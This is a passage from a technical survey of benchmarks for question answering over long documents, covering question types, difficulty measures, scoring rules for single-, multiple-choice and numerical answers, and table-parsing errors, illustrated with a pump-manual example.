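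Four categories depend on where the evidence lies. Intra-Doc Reasoning questions (40) require combining distant sections of one long document, and Project Related questions (40) require combining several documents from one project. High Level questions (10) require knowledge spread across the whole collection. Miscellaneous questions (20) cover informal files in odd places, such as a chat channel for jokes.

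Three more types are defined by the reasoning they require. Constrained questions (30) contain conditions that rule out all but one of several similar documents. Conflicting Info questions (20) use pairs of documents in which one overrides the other, as Revision C overrides Revision B. Completeness questions (20) require the system to find every relevant document, because a count or list is wrong if one is missing. Info Not Found (20) covers questions without an answer.

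The remaining types, Basic (175 questions) and Semantic (125), are alike on all four properties. Both take their answer from one document and differ only in wording. For Semantic questions, the researchers told the model to avoid the document's own words and phrase the question indirectly. For the pump manual, a Semantic question might ask how hard to tighten the middle-sized flange bolt after oiling it, where a Basic one would ask for the torque of a lubricated M16 bolt. With keyword search, a system using GPT-5.4 to write the answers got 79.4 per cent of the Basic questions right and 44.8 per cent of the Semantic ones.

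Wording is therefore a fifth property, and a test that ignores it may confuse hard phrasing with hard reasoning. *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (Fensore, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 generated questions, each either simple or complex and worded either close to or far from the document's vocabulary. A keyword-search system with a small language model answered them, and each answer was scored by its similarity to a reference answer. Distant vocabulary lowered the average score from 0.655 to 0.578, while simple and complex questions differed by only 0.018. When the vocabulary was distant, complexity made no difference, probably because the search had already failed. The study tested one system on web pages, and keyword search is especially sensitive to wording, so the effect may be smaller with other retrievers.

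### Difficulty as a sum of three counts

Tatarinov, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *KG-MuLQA*, did without named types and described each question by three counts. Their documents were 170 credit agreements, which are loan contracts that companies file with the US securities regulator. Annotators marked the people, organisations, roles and locations in each contract, and the researchers turned these into a graph of linked facts, such as a person's position at a company. A program then filled question templates from the graph, which produced 20,139 questions. The level of a question is

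$$L = H + P + S$$

Here $H$ is the number of hops (links in the graph that lead to the answer), from 1 to 3. $P$ is 0 if the question has one answer and 1 if it may have several. $S$ is the number of set operations, such as finding what two people have in common or excluding what one of them has, from 0 to 3. A question asking for Jane Smith's position is level 1, which counts as easy. A question asking which positions she holds that neither of two colleagues holds is level 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, which counts as hard.

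The formula gives one hop the same weight as one set operation when it measures difficulty. "Who is the treasurer of the company at this address?" follows three links, while "What position does Smith hold that Doe does not?" follows one link and counts as two set operations, so both have level 3. The two questions need quite different skills, and there is no reason to expect the same score on both.

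Scores fell as the level rose. The researchers gave each model the whole contract, or large parts of the longest ones, so the models didn't have to search. The share of "Not Found" replies rose from 15.0 per cent at level 1 to 77.4 per cent at level 5, although the contracts contained the answers. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the 16 models tested, word overlap with the reference answer fell from 0.67 on easy questions to 0.12 on hard ones. Human performance stayed stable across the levels, which is good evidence that the hard questions were fair. However, the models are now old, and they had to answer up to 50 questions in one prompt, which may have made them skip the difficult ones.

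### The same name for different things

*XL-DocBench* and *CoverSynth* both have a compliance type with much the same meaning, and most lists of question types have a separate group for questions without an answer. Other type names are less consistent in meaning from list to list.

Brehme and Jatowt call any question that combines several sources "multi-hop", even if the system can search for all of them at once. Sun and colleagues reserve "true multi-hop reasoning" for questions where one result reveals what to search for next, and they leave that type to future work. Tatarinov and colleagues define a hop as a link between two facts in a single contract. "Multi-hop" scores from the three tests would therefore measure three different abilities.

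The term "reasoning" also has no fixed meaning. In *LongDocURL* (2024), a test on long documents with text, tables and figures, it means reasoning with numbers, but an Intra-Doc Reasoning question may involve no numbers. *UNIDOC-BENCH* (2025), a test of retrieval from text and images, uses "answer type" for the kind of evidence a question needs, such as text or a table, while Fensore and colleagues use it for the form of the response. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, "completeness" is both a category of question and a measure of how many of the required facts an answer contains.

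People also disagree when they apply a single list of question types. Fensore and colleagues asked two annotators to check fine-grained categories on 60 questions. Agreement was 28.6 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance, even though a match on the broader parent category counted as agreement.

Scores from different tests are therefore hard to compare, even when the labels match. Suppose a system answers 60 per cent of calculation questions correctly when the numbers are in one document, and 20 per cent when they are in two. If 80 of a test's 100 calculation questions need one document and the rest need two, the system scores 52 per cent. If only 20 need one document, it scores 28 per cent. Both scores would appear under the label "calculation", although the system is the same.

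A test can record each property of a question separately. The public records of *XL-DocBench* separately list the answer format, the number of documents with evidence, the reasoning type and whether an answer exists. Researchers can then select, for example, the numerical questions that need one document and compare them with similar questions in other tests.

### Whether the types predict difficulty

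A type is useful for diagnosis if it helps predict where a system will fail. The *XL-DocBench* paper tests this on 27 combinations of model and method. It tests seven models directly, all of them with page text and five also with page images. The models are GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, and four Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and two sizes of Qwen3.5). The paper also runs all except the Qwen models inside three existing search systems, MDocAgent, SimpleDoc and DeepRead, which retrieve pages from the PDF files and pass them to the model.

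Every model tested on both page text and page images scored higher with text, by 2.5 to 10.4 points. The best system overall was SimpleDoc with GPT-5.4, at 44.0 per cent. It scored 44.9 per cent on engineering documents, so these were about as hard as the rest. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the eleven question types that have answers. The question counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the last column gives the 95 per cent margin of error for SimpleDoc's score.

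| Type | Questions | GPT-5.2, page text | GPT-5.4, page text | Claude Opus 4.6, page text | SimpleDoc with GPT-5.4 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 235 | 19.1 | 31.5 | 38.7 | 48.5 | ± 6 |
| Reference chain | 234 | 28.2 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 41.0 | ± 6 |
| Coverage | 182 | 25.8 | 30.8 | 29.1 | 28.0 | ± 7 |
| Ranking | 176 | 17.6 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 35.8 | ± 7 |
| Set difference | 118 | 25.4 | 33.9 | 31.4 | 36.4 | ± 9 |
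| Reconciliation | 115 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 39.1 | 41.7 | ± 9 |
| Compliance | 61 | 26.2 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 49.2 | ± 13 |
| Temporal | 58 | 13.8 | 36.2 | 34.5 | 46.6 | ± 13 |
| Counterfactual | 58 | 13.8 | 31.0 | 37.9 | 55.2 | ± 13 |
| Aggregation | 47 | 4.3 | 27.7 | 46.8 | 51.1 | ± 14 |
| Consistency | 21 | 19.0 | 23.8 | 47.6 | 47.6 | ± 21 |

The best scores were 55.2 per cent on counterfactual questions and 51.1 on aggregation, but only 36.4 on set difference, 35.8 on ranking and 30.8 on coverage. According to the paper, this is because models calculate reasonably well once they have the right evidence but have trouble keeping track of a full set of candidates. For example, a counterfactual question about the pump manual needs one or two numbers from one table, while a coverage question needs every bolt on the parts list, so one missed line makes the answer wrong.

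The explanation fits SimpleDoc with GPT-5.4, which scores 33 per cent on the 476 ranking, coverage and set-difference questions and 53 per cent on the 105 counterfactual and aggregation questions, a gap of 20 points, give or take about 10. But the gap nearly disappears when GPT-5.4 reads the page text directly (28 and 30 per cent), and it reverses for GPT-5.2 (23 and 10 per cent). The types therefore do not have a fixed order of difficulty. A good page search seems to help most with questions that depend on a few figures. It did not help with coverage questions, on which SimpleDoc scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 on its own.

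Scoring may explain part of the gap. The evaluation code in the paper accepts a number within 5 per cent of the reference, so 170 would count as correct if the reference were 176, while a text answer has to contain the reference or match it closely. Counterfactual and aggregation questions probably have numerical answers more often than other types, which would make them easier to get right.

The other tests also suggest that questions asking for complete sets are hard. When Tatarinov and colleagues added set operations and kept the other two counts fixed, scores fell consistently. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Completeness was the hardest category overall, with 35 to 40 per cent correct for keyword search, embedding search and an agent. But the types that sound more complicated were not always harder. Keyword search scored 85 per cent on Intra-Doc Reasoning, compared with 79.4 on Basic questions.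 Fensore and colleagues also found higher scores on questions that compare concepts than on those that ask for an exact phrase, though their similarity measure may favour longer answers.

### Small groups and a later rescoring

Some of these types have too few questions to support firm conclusions. *XL-DocBench* has only 21 consistency questions, so each is worth almost 5 percentage points, and the scores of 23.8 and 47.6 per cent in the table represent 5 and 10 correct answers. It has 58 counterfactual questions, so the true figure behind the score of 55.2 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 68 per cent. The best score among 27 systems is also probably due in part to luck, which has a larger effect when there are few questions. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, five of the ten categories have 20 questions or fewer, and the 90 per cent for keyword search on Conflicting Info represents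 18 correct answers out of 20.

The ranking of the systems has also changed since the paper. The public release of *XL-DocBench* has a stricter scoring program and only 1,345 questions, because it omits those whose source documents were not approved for use in RAG. GPT-5.4 with page text now leads at 38.4 per cent, and SimpleDoc with GPT-5.4 has fallen from 44.0 to 36.2 per cent. The omitted questions can't fully account for SimpleDoc's fall. It had 668 correct answers in the paper and has 487 in the release, a loss of 181, but only 174 questions were removed, so at least some answers that passed under the old rules must now fail.

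SimpleDoc's high scores on counterfactual and aggregation questions were calculated with the old scoring method, so the gap between question types may be smaller under the new one. Anyone can recalculate the results for each type because the release includes a score for every question. The release doesn't include any model newer than GPT-5.4, so neither set of results covers the strongest models of late 2026. Those models would probably score higher, but the ranking of the question types could change again, as it did between GPT-5.2 and SimpleDoc.

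## Questions with one right option and questions with several

Tests often list the possible answers because a program can then mark a reply by comparing letters. Free answers are harder to mark. MMLongBench-Doc, a test with 1,082 questions about 135 PDF files, compared the text of each answer with the answer key, so a system that wrote 1,358,000 got no mark where the key had 1358000. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) replaced this comparison with a language model that judges whether the answer means the same as the key. Such model judges can be costly and biased, and *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) gives both drawbacks as reasons for offering four options with every question.

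Listed options also help the system because it can guess, rule out some options without reading the document, and recognise the right answer rather than produce it. Someone also has to write plausible wrong options, known as distractors, for every question.

### Correcting a score for guessing

A system that picks blindly among $k$ options is right $1/k$ of the time, or 25 per cent with four options. Suppose it knows the answers to a share $c$ of the questions and picks blindly on the rest. Its expected score is

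$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{k}$$

and solving for $c$ gives the corrected score:

$$c = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

After correction for guessing, a score of 64 per cent becomes 52 per cent with four options and 28 per cent with two. The correction does not change the ranking of systems when every question on a test has the same number of options, though with four options it widens the gaps between scores by a third. It matters more when someone compares tests with different numbers of options, or a single-choice score with a score on open questions.

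The formula assumes that a system either knows an answer or guesses at random, which is too simple. A system that can always rule out two of the four options and guesses between the others will get about half the questions right, and the formula estimates that it knows a third of the answers. But if the remaining options are 150 and 160 N·m, the system doesn't know the torque a mechanic needs.

Some replies contain no valid choice, so Bai and colleagues also report scores that count each missing choice as a quarter of a correct answer. Their human reviewers gave up on 8 per cent of the questions, and giving them the same credit would raise the human score from 53.7 to about 55.7 per cent. That would halve the four-point lead of the best model in the original experiment, which scored 57.7 per cent.

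### Wrong options that show what went wrong

A good distractor is the answer that a particular mistake would produce. The wrong options in the single-choice question about the pump manual, which asks for the Revision C torque for a lubricated M16 bolt, are distractors of this kind.

| Option | Where the number stands | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Revision B, M16, lubricated | The system used the old revision |
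| 160 | Revision C, M16, lubricated | The system read the right cell |
| 200 | Revision C, M16, dry | The system read the wrong column |
| 290 | Revision C, M20, lubricated | The system read the wrong row |

Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 such questions correctly. If its 30 errors are spread evenly over the three kinds of wrong option, it may be guessing. If 25 of them are values from the old revision, the developers should look at how the system handles versions. Choosing 150 narrows down the cause but doesn't identify it, because the retriever may have found only the Revision B table, or the generator may have received both tables and used the wrong one.

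A multiple-choice question can reveal a system's mistakes only if each mistake leads to a different number. For a lubricated M12 bolt, both revisions of the manual give 60 N·m, so a system that reads the old one still gets the mark and nobody notices the error. The wrong options also have to be believable. If the options for the M16 bolt were 2, 160, 9,000 and 50,000 N·m, anyone familiar with bolts could answer without the manual.

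### Options that give the answer away

The wording of the options can reveal the answer too. Writers tend to add conditions to the right option so that nobody can dispute it, which makes it the longest. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a set of about 256,000 questions from Taiwanese examinations, drops items whose right option is far longer than the wrong ones.

A guesser can also benefit when the right options are unevenly spread across positions. In *LongBench v2*, the right option is A for about 19 per cent of the questions, B for 25, C for 30 and D for 26. A program that always answers C would score about 30 per cent, five points above the official guessing rate. Some language models also prefer or avoid certain letters regardless of the option's content. One remedy is to ask each question four times, with the right answer in each position once, and average the results. Always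 answering C then scores exactly 25 per cent, but the test costs four times as much to run.

Running the test without the documents shows how well a model can score using only the answer options and its memory. Bai and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, then a leading model.

| Group of questions | Number | With the document | Without the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 175 | 48.6% | 40.0% |
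| Several documents | 125 | 44.0% | 25.6% |
| Learning from a long text, such as a user guide | 81 | 58.0% | 32.1% |
| All questions, including three smaller groups | 503 | 50.1% | 33.1% |

On questions about one document, reading it added only 8.6 points. Bai and colleagues think the models had probably seen some of these documents in training. The models may also have used general knowledge to rule out some wrong options, and this experiment can't separate the two causes. Asking the same questions without documents or options would help, because if the model then fails, the options were probably giving the answer away. A no-document filter like the one in *XL-DocBench* would remove questions affected by either cause.

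### Scores on LongBench v2

*LongBench v2* is one of the best-known single-choice tests on long documents. Its 503 questions are about texts of 8,000 to about two million words, with a median of 54,000. The 97 annotators uploaded documents they had read or used and wrote questions about them. Three fast language models then tried each question, and the annotator had to revise it if all three got it right. Next, one of 24 expert reviewers tried it with search tools and sent it back if they found the answer within three minutes. The researchers later checked 70 questions and found two with faulty answers (about 3 per cent).

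The test includes 40 questions about user guides for electronic devices, software and instruments, the closest match to the pump manual. Reviewers got 63 per cent of these right and took a median of 9.9 minutes per question. Their overall score of 53.7 per cent doesn't measure how well people read such documents, because they had at most 15 minutes per question and the annotators had to revise the questions that reviewers answered quickly.

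Older single-choice tests had become too easy for good models. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025), GPT-4o scored 93.1 per cent on the single-choice part of ∞Bench when given passages from novel-length texts in their original order. It scored 91.2 per cent on QuALITY, which has texts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, when given the full text. *LongBench v2* left more room for improvement.

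The newest models on the official LongBench v2 leaderboard are from mid-2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is first at 63.3 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen team published newer results with its Qwen3.5 model. The last column below shows scores after the correction for guessing.

| Model | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.2% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.2% | 50.9% |
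| Kimi K2.5 | 61.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| Human reviewers, 15 minutes | 53.7% | 38.3% |

With 503 questions, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The table omits the strongest models of late 2026, which may well score higher.

The choice of questions can also change how models rank. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a new Korean language model, found Chinese characters in 87 of the 503 questions, although the test is supposed to be in English. On the full set, Qwen3.5 scored 64.6 per cent, GLM-5.1 63.8 and A.X K2 62.2. Without the 87 questions, A.X K2 rose to 63.9 and overtook GLM-5.1, which fell to 63.2. Removing them also cut 40 per cent of the questions about code, so the subject matter changed as well as the language. Qwen3.5's score on the full set was 1.4 points, or seven questions, higher than in its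 developer's own table, which shows how much two runs of the same test can vary.

It is unclear whether the test requires reading a whole document. Bai and colleagues split the texts into 512-token chunks and gave the models between 4 and 256 of them. Qwen2.5-72B did best with about 32,000 tokens of retrieved text, scoring 4.1 points higher than with its full 128,000-token window. GPT-4o did best with the most text. Bai and colleagues concluded that retrieval alone could not solve the questions.

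Newer models need less text at a time. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, stored the documents as files and let a model read parts of them with ordinary command-line tools. They compared this with supplying the whole input on seven tests, including *LongBench v2*. With file access, Claude Opus 4.5 lost no more than 0.4 points on any test, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained at least one point on every test. On *LongBench v2*, Claude Opus 4.5 worked with at most 16,000 tokens in view, and the total amount it read grew little as documents got longer. Most of these questions therefore seem to depend on a small part of the text, and the difficulty is finding that part and reasoning from it.

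### Scoring several right options

A multiple-answer question is harder to answer correctly by guessing. Four options allow 15 non-empty sets, so a random set is right one time in 15, compared with one time in four for a single-choice question. Scoring multiple-answer questions also requires a rule for answers that are partly right.

Take a question with four options: under Revision C, which of these settings are above 150 but below 250 N·m?

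- A: lubricated M16 (160)
- B: dry M16 (200)
- C: lubricated M20 (290)
- D: dry M12 (80)

The correct answer is {A, B}. A system that ignores the upper limit answers {A, B, C}. Five common scoring methods give this answer quite different scores.

Exact match gives 1 if the chosen set equals the key and 0 otherwise, so the answer gets 0. Option-by-option accuracy is the share of options that the system treated correctly, whether by choosing a right one or leaving out a wrong one. Here the system was right about A, B and D, which gives 3/4. The remaining measures compare the chosen set $S$ with the key $K$. Overlap, also called the Jaccard index, divides the options in both sets by the options in either:

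$$J = \frac{|S \cap K|}{|S \cup K|} = \frac{2}{3}$$

F1 combines precision (the share of chosen options that are right, here 2/3) and recall (the share of right options that the system chose, here 1):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|S \cap K|}{|S| + |K|} = \frac{4}{5}$$

Some examinations use a stricter form of partial credit. An answer earns credit for the share of the right options it contains, but only if it contains no wrong ones, so {A, B, C} scores 0. The next table shows how other possible answers score under all five rules.

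| Answer | Exact match | Option by option | Overlap | F1 | Part credit if nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 |
| {A} | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| {A, C} | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| No option | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of these measures, option-by-option accuracy gives the highest score to a system that selects nothing. With ten options and two right ones, an empty answer would score 80 per cent. F1 and overlap are fairer in this case, but a system that selects every option still scores fairly well on them when many options are right.

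The strict form of part credit suits cases where a wrong inclusion does more harm than an omission. It also means a system should be more confident in an option before including it. Suppose a system is certain that A is right and that C and D are wrong, and believes with probability $q$ that B is right. Answering {A, B} scores $q$ on average. Answering {A} scores half a mark if B is right and a full mark if B is wrong, which averages $1 - q/2$. Including B is therefore better only if $q$ is above 2/3, compared with 1/2 under exact match. Rules that subtract marks for wrong answers also encourage caution.

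Exact match can make a fairly reliable system look poor. If a system judges each option correctly 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every option right on $0.9^4$, or about 66 per cent, of four-option questions. With 15 options, this falls to 21 per cent. But errors are rarely independent. With four options, exact match stays at 90 per cent if the errors always occur on the same questions, perhaps because the system had the wrong page, and drops to 60 per cent if no two occur on the same question. Reliability per option therefore has to be calculated from the individual answers, not from the exact-match score.

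The question also determines which errors a scoring rule can detect. A system that swaps the dry and lubricated columns reads the four values as 200, 160, 390 and 60, but it still answers {A, B} and gets full marks under every rule.

A strict scoring rule can greatly lower a model's score. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports results on 615 questions about business cases under two rules, Standard and the stricter Complete Answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4 per cent under Standard and 49.6 per cent under Complete Answer, and GPT-4 Turbo fell from 63.9 to 13.2 per cent.

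### Why models choose too few options

In *SATA-BENCH* (short for "select all that apply"), Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 27 language models on 1,604 questions, each with at least two right options. The questions cover reading comprehension, news, events, toxic language, biomedicine and law. The texts average about 2,500 words, so the benchmark tests the answer format more than the reading of long documents.

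OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact-match score, matching the key on 41.8 per cent of the questions, although 87.5 per cent of the options it chose were right. GPT-4.1 ranked below o3 on exact match (40.5 per cent) but above it on overlap (75.2 against 73.9). Llama 3.1 70B had one of the highest precision scores (89.6 per cent) but matched the key on only 17.9 per cent of the questions, and on average it chose 1.1 options too few. People without special knowledge also scored 17.9 per cent, which suggests that some of the questions are hard for anyone outside the field.

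Xu and colleagues then tried different versions of the questions on three models.

| Version | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Usual format | 33.0% |
| Options numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 | 35.5% |
| Lower-case letters | 30.7% |
| Instruction to examine each option in turn | 30.5% |
| Number of right options stated | 54.0% |
| Split into several single-choice questions | 45.5% |

In the last version, a question with three right and six wrong options became three questions, each with one right option and the same six wrong ones. The model had to get all three right to earn the mark. Xu and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the right options but don't know how many there are. This is a good explanation, but stating the number also makes the task easier by reducing the possible answers from 511 non-empty sets of options to 84 sets of three. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer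 ones may be better at deciding when to stop selecting options.

Choosing too few options would be a serious fault in maintenance work. If a mechanic asks which bolts need retightening after a repair and the system lists only three of the four, the pump may still leak even though every bolt listed is correct.

### Judging one option at a time

A test can also turn each option into a statement that the system must judge true or false. *DocNavRAG* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this with *LongBench v2* questions about user guides, producing 88 statements about 22 manuals that average about 81,000 tokens each. The paper uses these statements to evaluate an agent that moves through a map of each document's headings, sections and related passages.

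The agent judged 78.4 per cent of the statements correctly. The best competing agent, A-RAG, got 70.4 per cent, keyword search 65.3, dense search 58.9, and the weakest of the nine methods 47.9. Random guessing would get 50 per cent, so most of these scores look like moderate successes.

A program that always answers "false" is probably a better baseline than a coin flip. The original questions each have one right option in four, so the 88 statements could be all the options from 22 questions. If so, 22 statements are true and 66 are false, and the program would score 75 per cent. Xie and colleagues don't report the balance of true and false statements. On this assumption, only their own agent beat the program in the main experiment, by about three points.

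Xie and colleagues also ran both agents with six different language models. Their agent scored between 71.6 and 81.8 per cent and beat A-RAG each time, by 1.8 to 8.8 points. This is better evidence for their agent than the main result alone, but all the runs used the same 88 statements, and the margin of error on one score is about nine points. Answers to the four statements about a question also tend to be right or wrong together, so the real margin is larger.

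Two more measures would make the results easier to interpret. One is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on true and on false statements. A system that always answers "false" would score 50 per cent on this measure. The other is the share of original questions for which all four statements are judged correctly, on which the same system would score zero. If the agent's errors were independent, its 78.4 per cent accuracy per statement would mean it got all four right for only about 38 per cent of the questions.

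Judging each option separately doesn't correct every model's tendency to choose too few options. Xu and colleagues asked seven small models a yes-or-no question about each option. Exact match rose from 3.0 to 25.5 per cent for one version of Phi-3, but fell from 8.9 to 0.1 per cent for a small model derived from DeepSeek R1, which accepted nearly every option.

### Adding "none of the above"

A final option such as "none of the above" prevents a system from finding the answer by eliminating the others. In the pump question, a test maker could replace 160 with this option and leave 150, 200 and 290. The system then has to find the value in the manual and determine that it is missing from the list. A system that only picks the closest match would choose 150.

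A "none of the above" option has to appear in many questions and be right in only some of them, or its presence will give the answer away. It also differs from "the manual gives no value". The first is right for the lubricated M16 bolt, whose value is in the manual but not on the list, and the second is right for the M24 bolt, which has no value in the manual. A question has to offer both options to test whether a system can tell these cases apart.

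The *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes a test on Korean manufacturing with six ordinary options and a seventh for declining to answer. Of its 836 questions, 670 have a correct answer among the six. A system that never declined could therefore score up to 80 per cent in plain accuracy, so the researchers calculated one F1 score for answering and another for declining, and averaged them. A.X K2 ranked fourth of six models for answering and first for declining, and had the highest average.

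Choice Funnel, a method developed by Xu and colleagues, asks the model for its single best option, removes that option from the list and asks again. After the first choice, it adds "none of the above" to the list, and it stops when the model picks that option or when the model's confidence in a choice crosses a set threshold. The method also corrects for the model's preference for certain option letters, which the researchers estimate by shuffling the options on a tenth of the questions. On the seven small models, it beat separate yes-or-no questions by about 30 per cent in relative terms and needed about a third as many runs of the model. "None of the above" worked better than "I don't know" as the signal to stop.

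### Users who supply no options

A serious objection to multiple-choice tests is that real users don't supply a list of options, and the options affect the search as well as the answer. A mechanic, for example, asks for the torque without listing four possible values. When Bai and colleagues tested retrieval, they put the question and all four options into the search query, so the retriever had words and numbers that no ordinary user would provide.

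The text of the answer options can raise or lower a system's score compared with the same question without options. In the pump example, the numbers 150, 160, 200 and 290 would lead a keyword search straight to the torque tables. But the options match both tables equally well, because Revision B contains 150, 200 and 290, and Revision C contains 160, 200 and 290.

Some real tasks do come with a list. An inspector checks a pump against a set of requirements, and a buyer chooses among the parts in a catalogue. Xu and colleagues mention moderators who tag a post with every kind of abuse it contains. Answer options are also useful when a program can't easily mark the answer, such as an explanation of why a bearing overheats.

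For other questions, a test maker can show the options to the generator but not the retriever, or ask some questions both with and without options and report the difference. Questions with short numerical answers hardly need options. The test maker can keep the list of revealing wrong answers without showing it to the system, since a free answer of 150 N·m points to Revision B as clearly as choosing that option would.

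## Calculation questions and misread tables

The answer to a calculation question is a number that does not appear in the document, so the system has to read the right figures and calculate it from them. It can fail at either step, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the wrong answer alone.

Another question about the pump manual is "By what percentage is the lubricated M20 torque in Revision C lower than the dry torque?" Reaching the answer, 25.6 per cent, takes seven steps.

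1. Find Revision C's table of flange-bolt torques.
2. Bind the headers, which means working out which row belongs to the M20 bolt and which columns hold the dry and the lubricated values.
3. Read the two values, 390 and 290.
4. Fix the unit. Both values are in newton-metres, so the system can subtract one from the other directly.
5. Choose the formula. The words "lower than the dry one" make the dry value the base, which gives (390 − 290) / 390.
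6. Compute the result, 0.25641.
7. Round it to 25.6 per cent.

### Grading a number

A test that accepts only 25.6 scores by exact match. Many tests also accept numbers close to the reference and measure the distance by relative error:

$$\text{relative error} = \left|\frac{\hat{y} - y}{y}\right| \times 100\%$$

A system's answer passes if its relative error, measured against the reference answer, is within a set tolerance. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA* gives the example of an agent that answers 5.1 million when the reference answer is 5.2 million. The agent's answer is 1.9 per cent off, so it fails at a tolerance of 1 per cent and passes at 5 per cent.

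The next table shows one possible slip at each step of the M20 question, and how far the result lies from 25.6.

| Step | Slip | Answer | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the table | Opens Revision B | 25.6% | 0% |
| Bind the headers | Uses the M16 row | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Read the values | Reads 290 as 280 | 28.2% | 10.2% |
| Fix the unit | Converts only the lubricated value to pound-feet | 45.2% | 76.6% |
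| Choose the formula | Divides by the lubricated value | 34.5% | 34.8% |
| Compute | Swaps two digits of the result | 26.5% | 3.5% |
| Round | Rounds 290 / 390 to 0.74 before subtracting it from 1 | 26% | 1.6% |

The first slip doesn't change the answer because both revisions have the same M20 values. A tolerance of 1 per cent rejects all the others. A tolerance of 5 per cent accepts the last two, including the early rounding, which would probably be acceptable in mechanical work but not in accounting. At zero tolerance, 25.64 is marked wrong if the key is 25.6, so the question has to state the number of decimal places, which is one reason the Treasury questions are so long.

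A reading error can grow or shrink, as a percentage, when the figure is used in a calculation. Reading 290 N·m as 280 is an error of 3.4 per cent, but if the correct answer is a difference of 100 N·m, the result will be wrong by 10 per cent. Addition shrinks the error instead. Databricks saw a parser turn 508 into 608, an error of about 20 per cent. If that figure were one of twelve monthly amounts of about 500, the yearly total would be off by about 1.7 per cent and would pass at a tolerance of 5 per cent.

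Relative error is also a bad measure for some answers. It is undefined when the reference answer is zero, as it is for the question of how much the M20 torque changed between revisions. It is far too lenient for years, since a 5 per cent tolerance on 1995 would accept answers almost a century off.

### How strict the tolerance should be

*OfficeQA Pro* reports scores at tolerances of 0, 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent and uses 0 for its main results. Its runs without documents support a strict tolerance. In those runs, models scored below 3 per cent for exact answers but between 17 and 24 per cent at a tolerance of 5 per cent, because they could estimate from figures they remembered. On one question about the federal debt ratio, models remembered figures from a different government office and used the wrong definition of debt, but still came within about 0.5 per cent of the correct answer.

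Small tolerances can hide mistakes too. Databricks describes an agent that added up five years of government-held debt using figures from an issue of the Treasury Bulletin that a later issue had revised. Its total was off by 21 million dollars, or 0.01 per cent. Other mistakes exceed any sensible tolerance. One agent used fiscal-year figures for eight years of a calendar-year series and then fitted a curve to them, and its answer was 31.6 per cent away from the reference.

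Zero tolerance can also fail an answer that any reader would accept. One person who took the test wrote 19.519 trillion where the question asked for millions and the key had 19,519,306. The two amounts differ by less than 0.002 per cent.

Units and format therefore need separate rules. 0.256 and 25.6 per cent are the same quantity, but a program that compares only the digits finds a relative error of 99 per cent. The grading program for *OfficeQA Pro* first standardizes punctuation, mathematical symbols and common abbreviations. It requires both the text and the numbers to match for dates and answers in several parts, and it tolerates small differences in form for the few answers in words. A test maker can reduce the problem by stating the unit in the question, but then the test also measures whether the system follows instructions, which matters a good deal to a user who copies the number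 into a spreadsheet.

Publishing scores at several tolerances is the most useful practice. If a score rises steeply as the tolerance increases from 0 to 1 per cent, the system is probably finding the right figures and losing precision afterwards. If the score stays flat, the errors are too large to come from rounding.

### How a table is misread

Many wrong calculations start with errors made before any arithmetic, including scanning errors, as when 508 becomes 608. *OfficeQA Pro* reproduces a table of government spending from a 1950 issue in which a good modern parser still got the entries for two months wrong. The parsed text does not show which digits are wrong.

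Columns can shift when a cell is blank. Suppose the pump table had a row for an M10 bolt with no dry value and a lubricated value of 35. A parser that skips the empty cell moves the 35 one place to the left, under "dry". Databricks saw shifts like this attach numbers to the wrong headers.

Merged cells cause a related error. If the heading "steel flange" spanned two columns in the manual and "cast-iron flange" spanned the next two, a parser might attach each heading only to the first column beneath it. The parsed table would then have two columns for lubricated threads and no way to tell which flange each belongs to.

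Footnotes and units often sit outside the table's grid, so they are easy to lose. An asterisk beside 290 might lead to a note that the value applies only to plated bolts. Without the note, 290 seems to apply to all bolts. Losing a unit can cause a larger error. The Treasury Bulletin gave customs duties in thousands of dollars in March 1941 and holdings of government debt in millions in March 1980, and a system that confuses the two units is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

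A system can also receive an error-free table and read the neighbouring cell instead of the correct one. In financial tables, neighbouring entries have similar names, such as "total public debt securities" and "total interest-bearing public debt", which people also mix up.

Splitting documents into chunks for search can cut off headers that the parser kept, as it did in the Gujarat report. *OfficeQA Pro* tested its own agent on the Treasury documents, split into chunks of 1,024 tokens and indexed by embeddings. The agent scored 37.1 per cent, averaged over three models. Adding the bulletin's name and date, the page header and the titles of any tables or sections on the page to each chunk raised the average to 44.3 per cent. An agent that could open the files and read around a figure averaged 50.4 per cent.

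### When the retriever returns only part of a table

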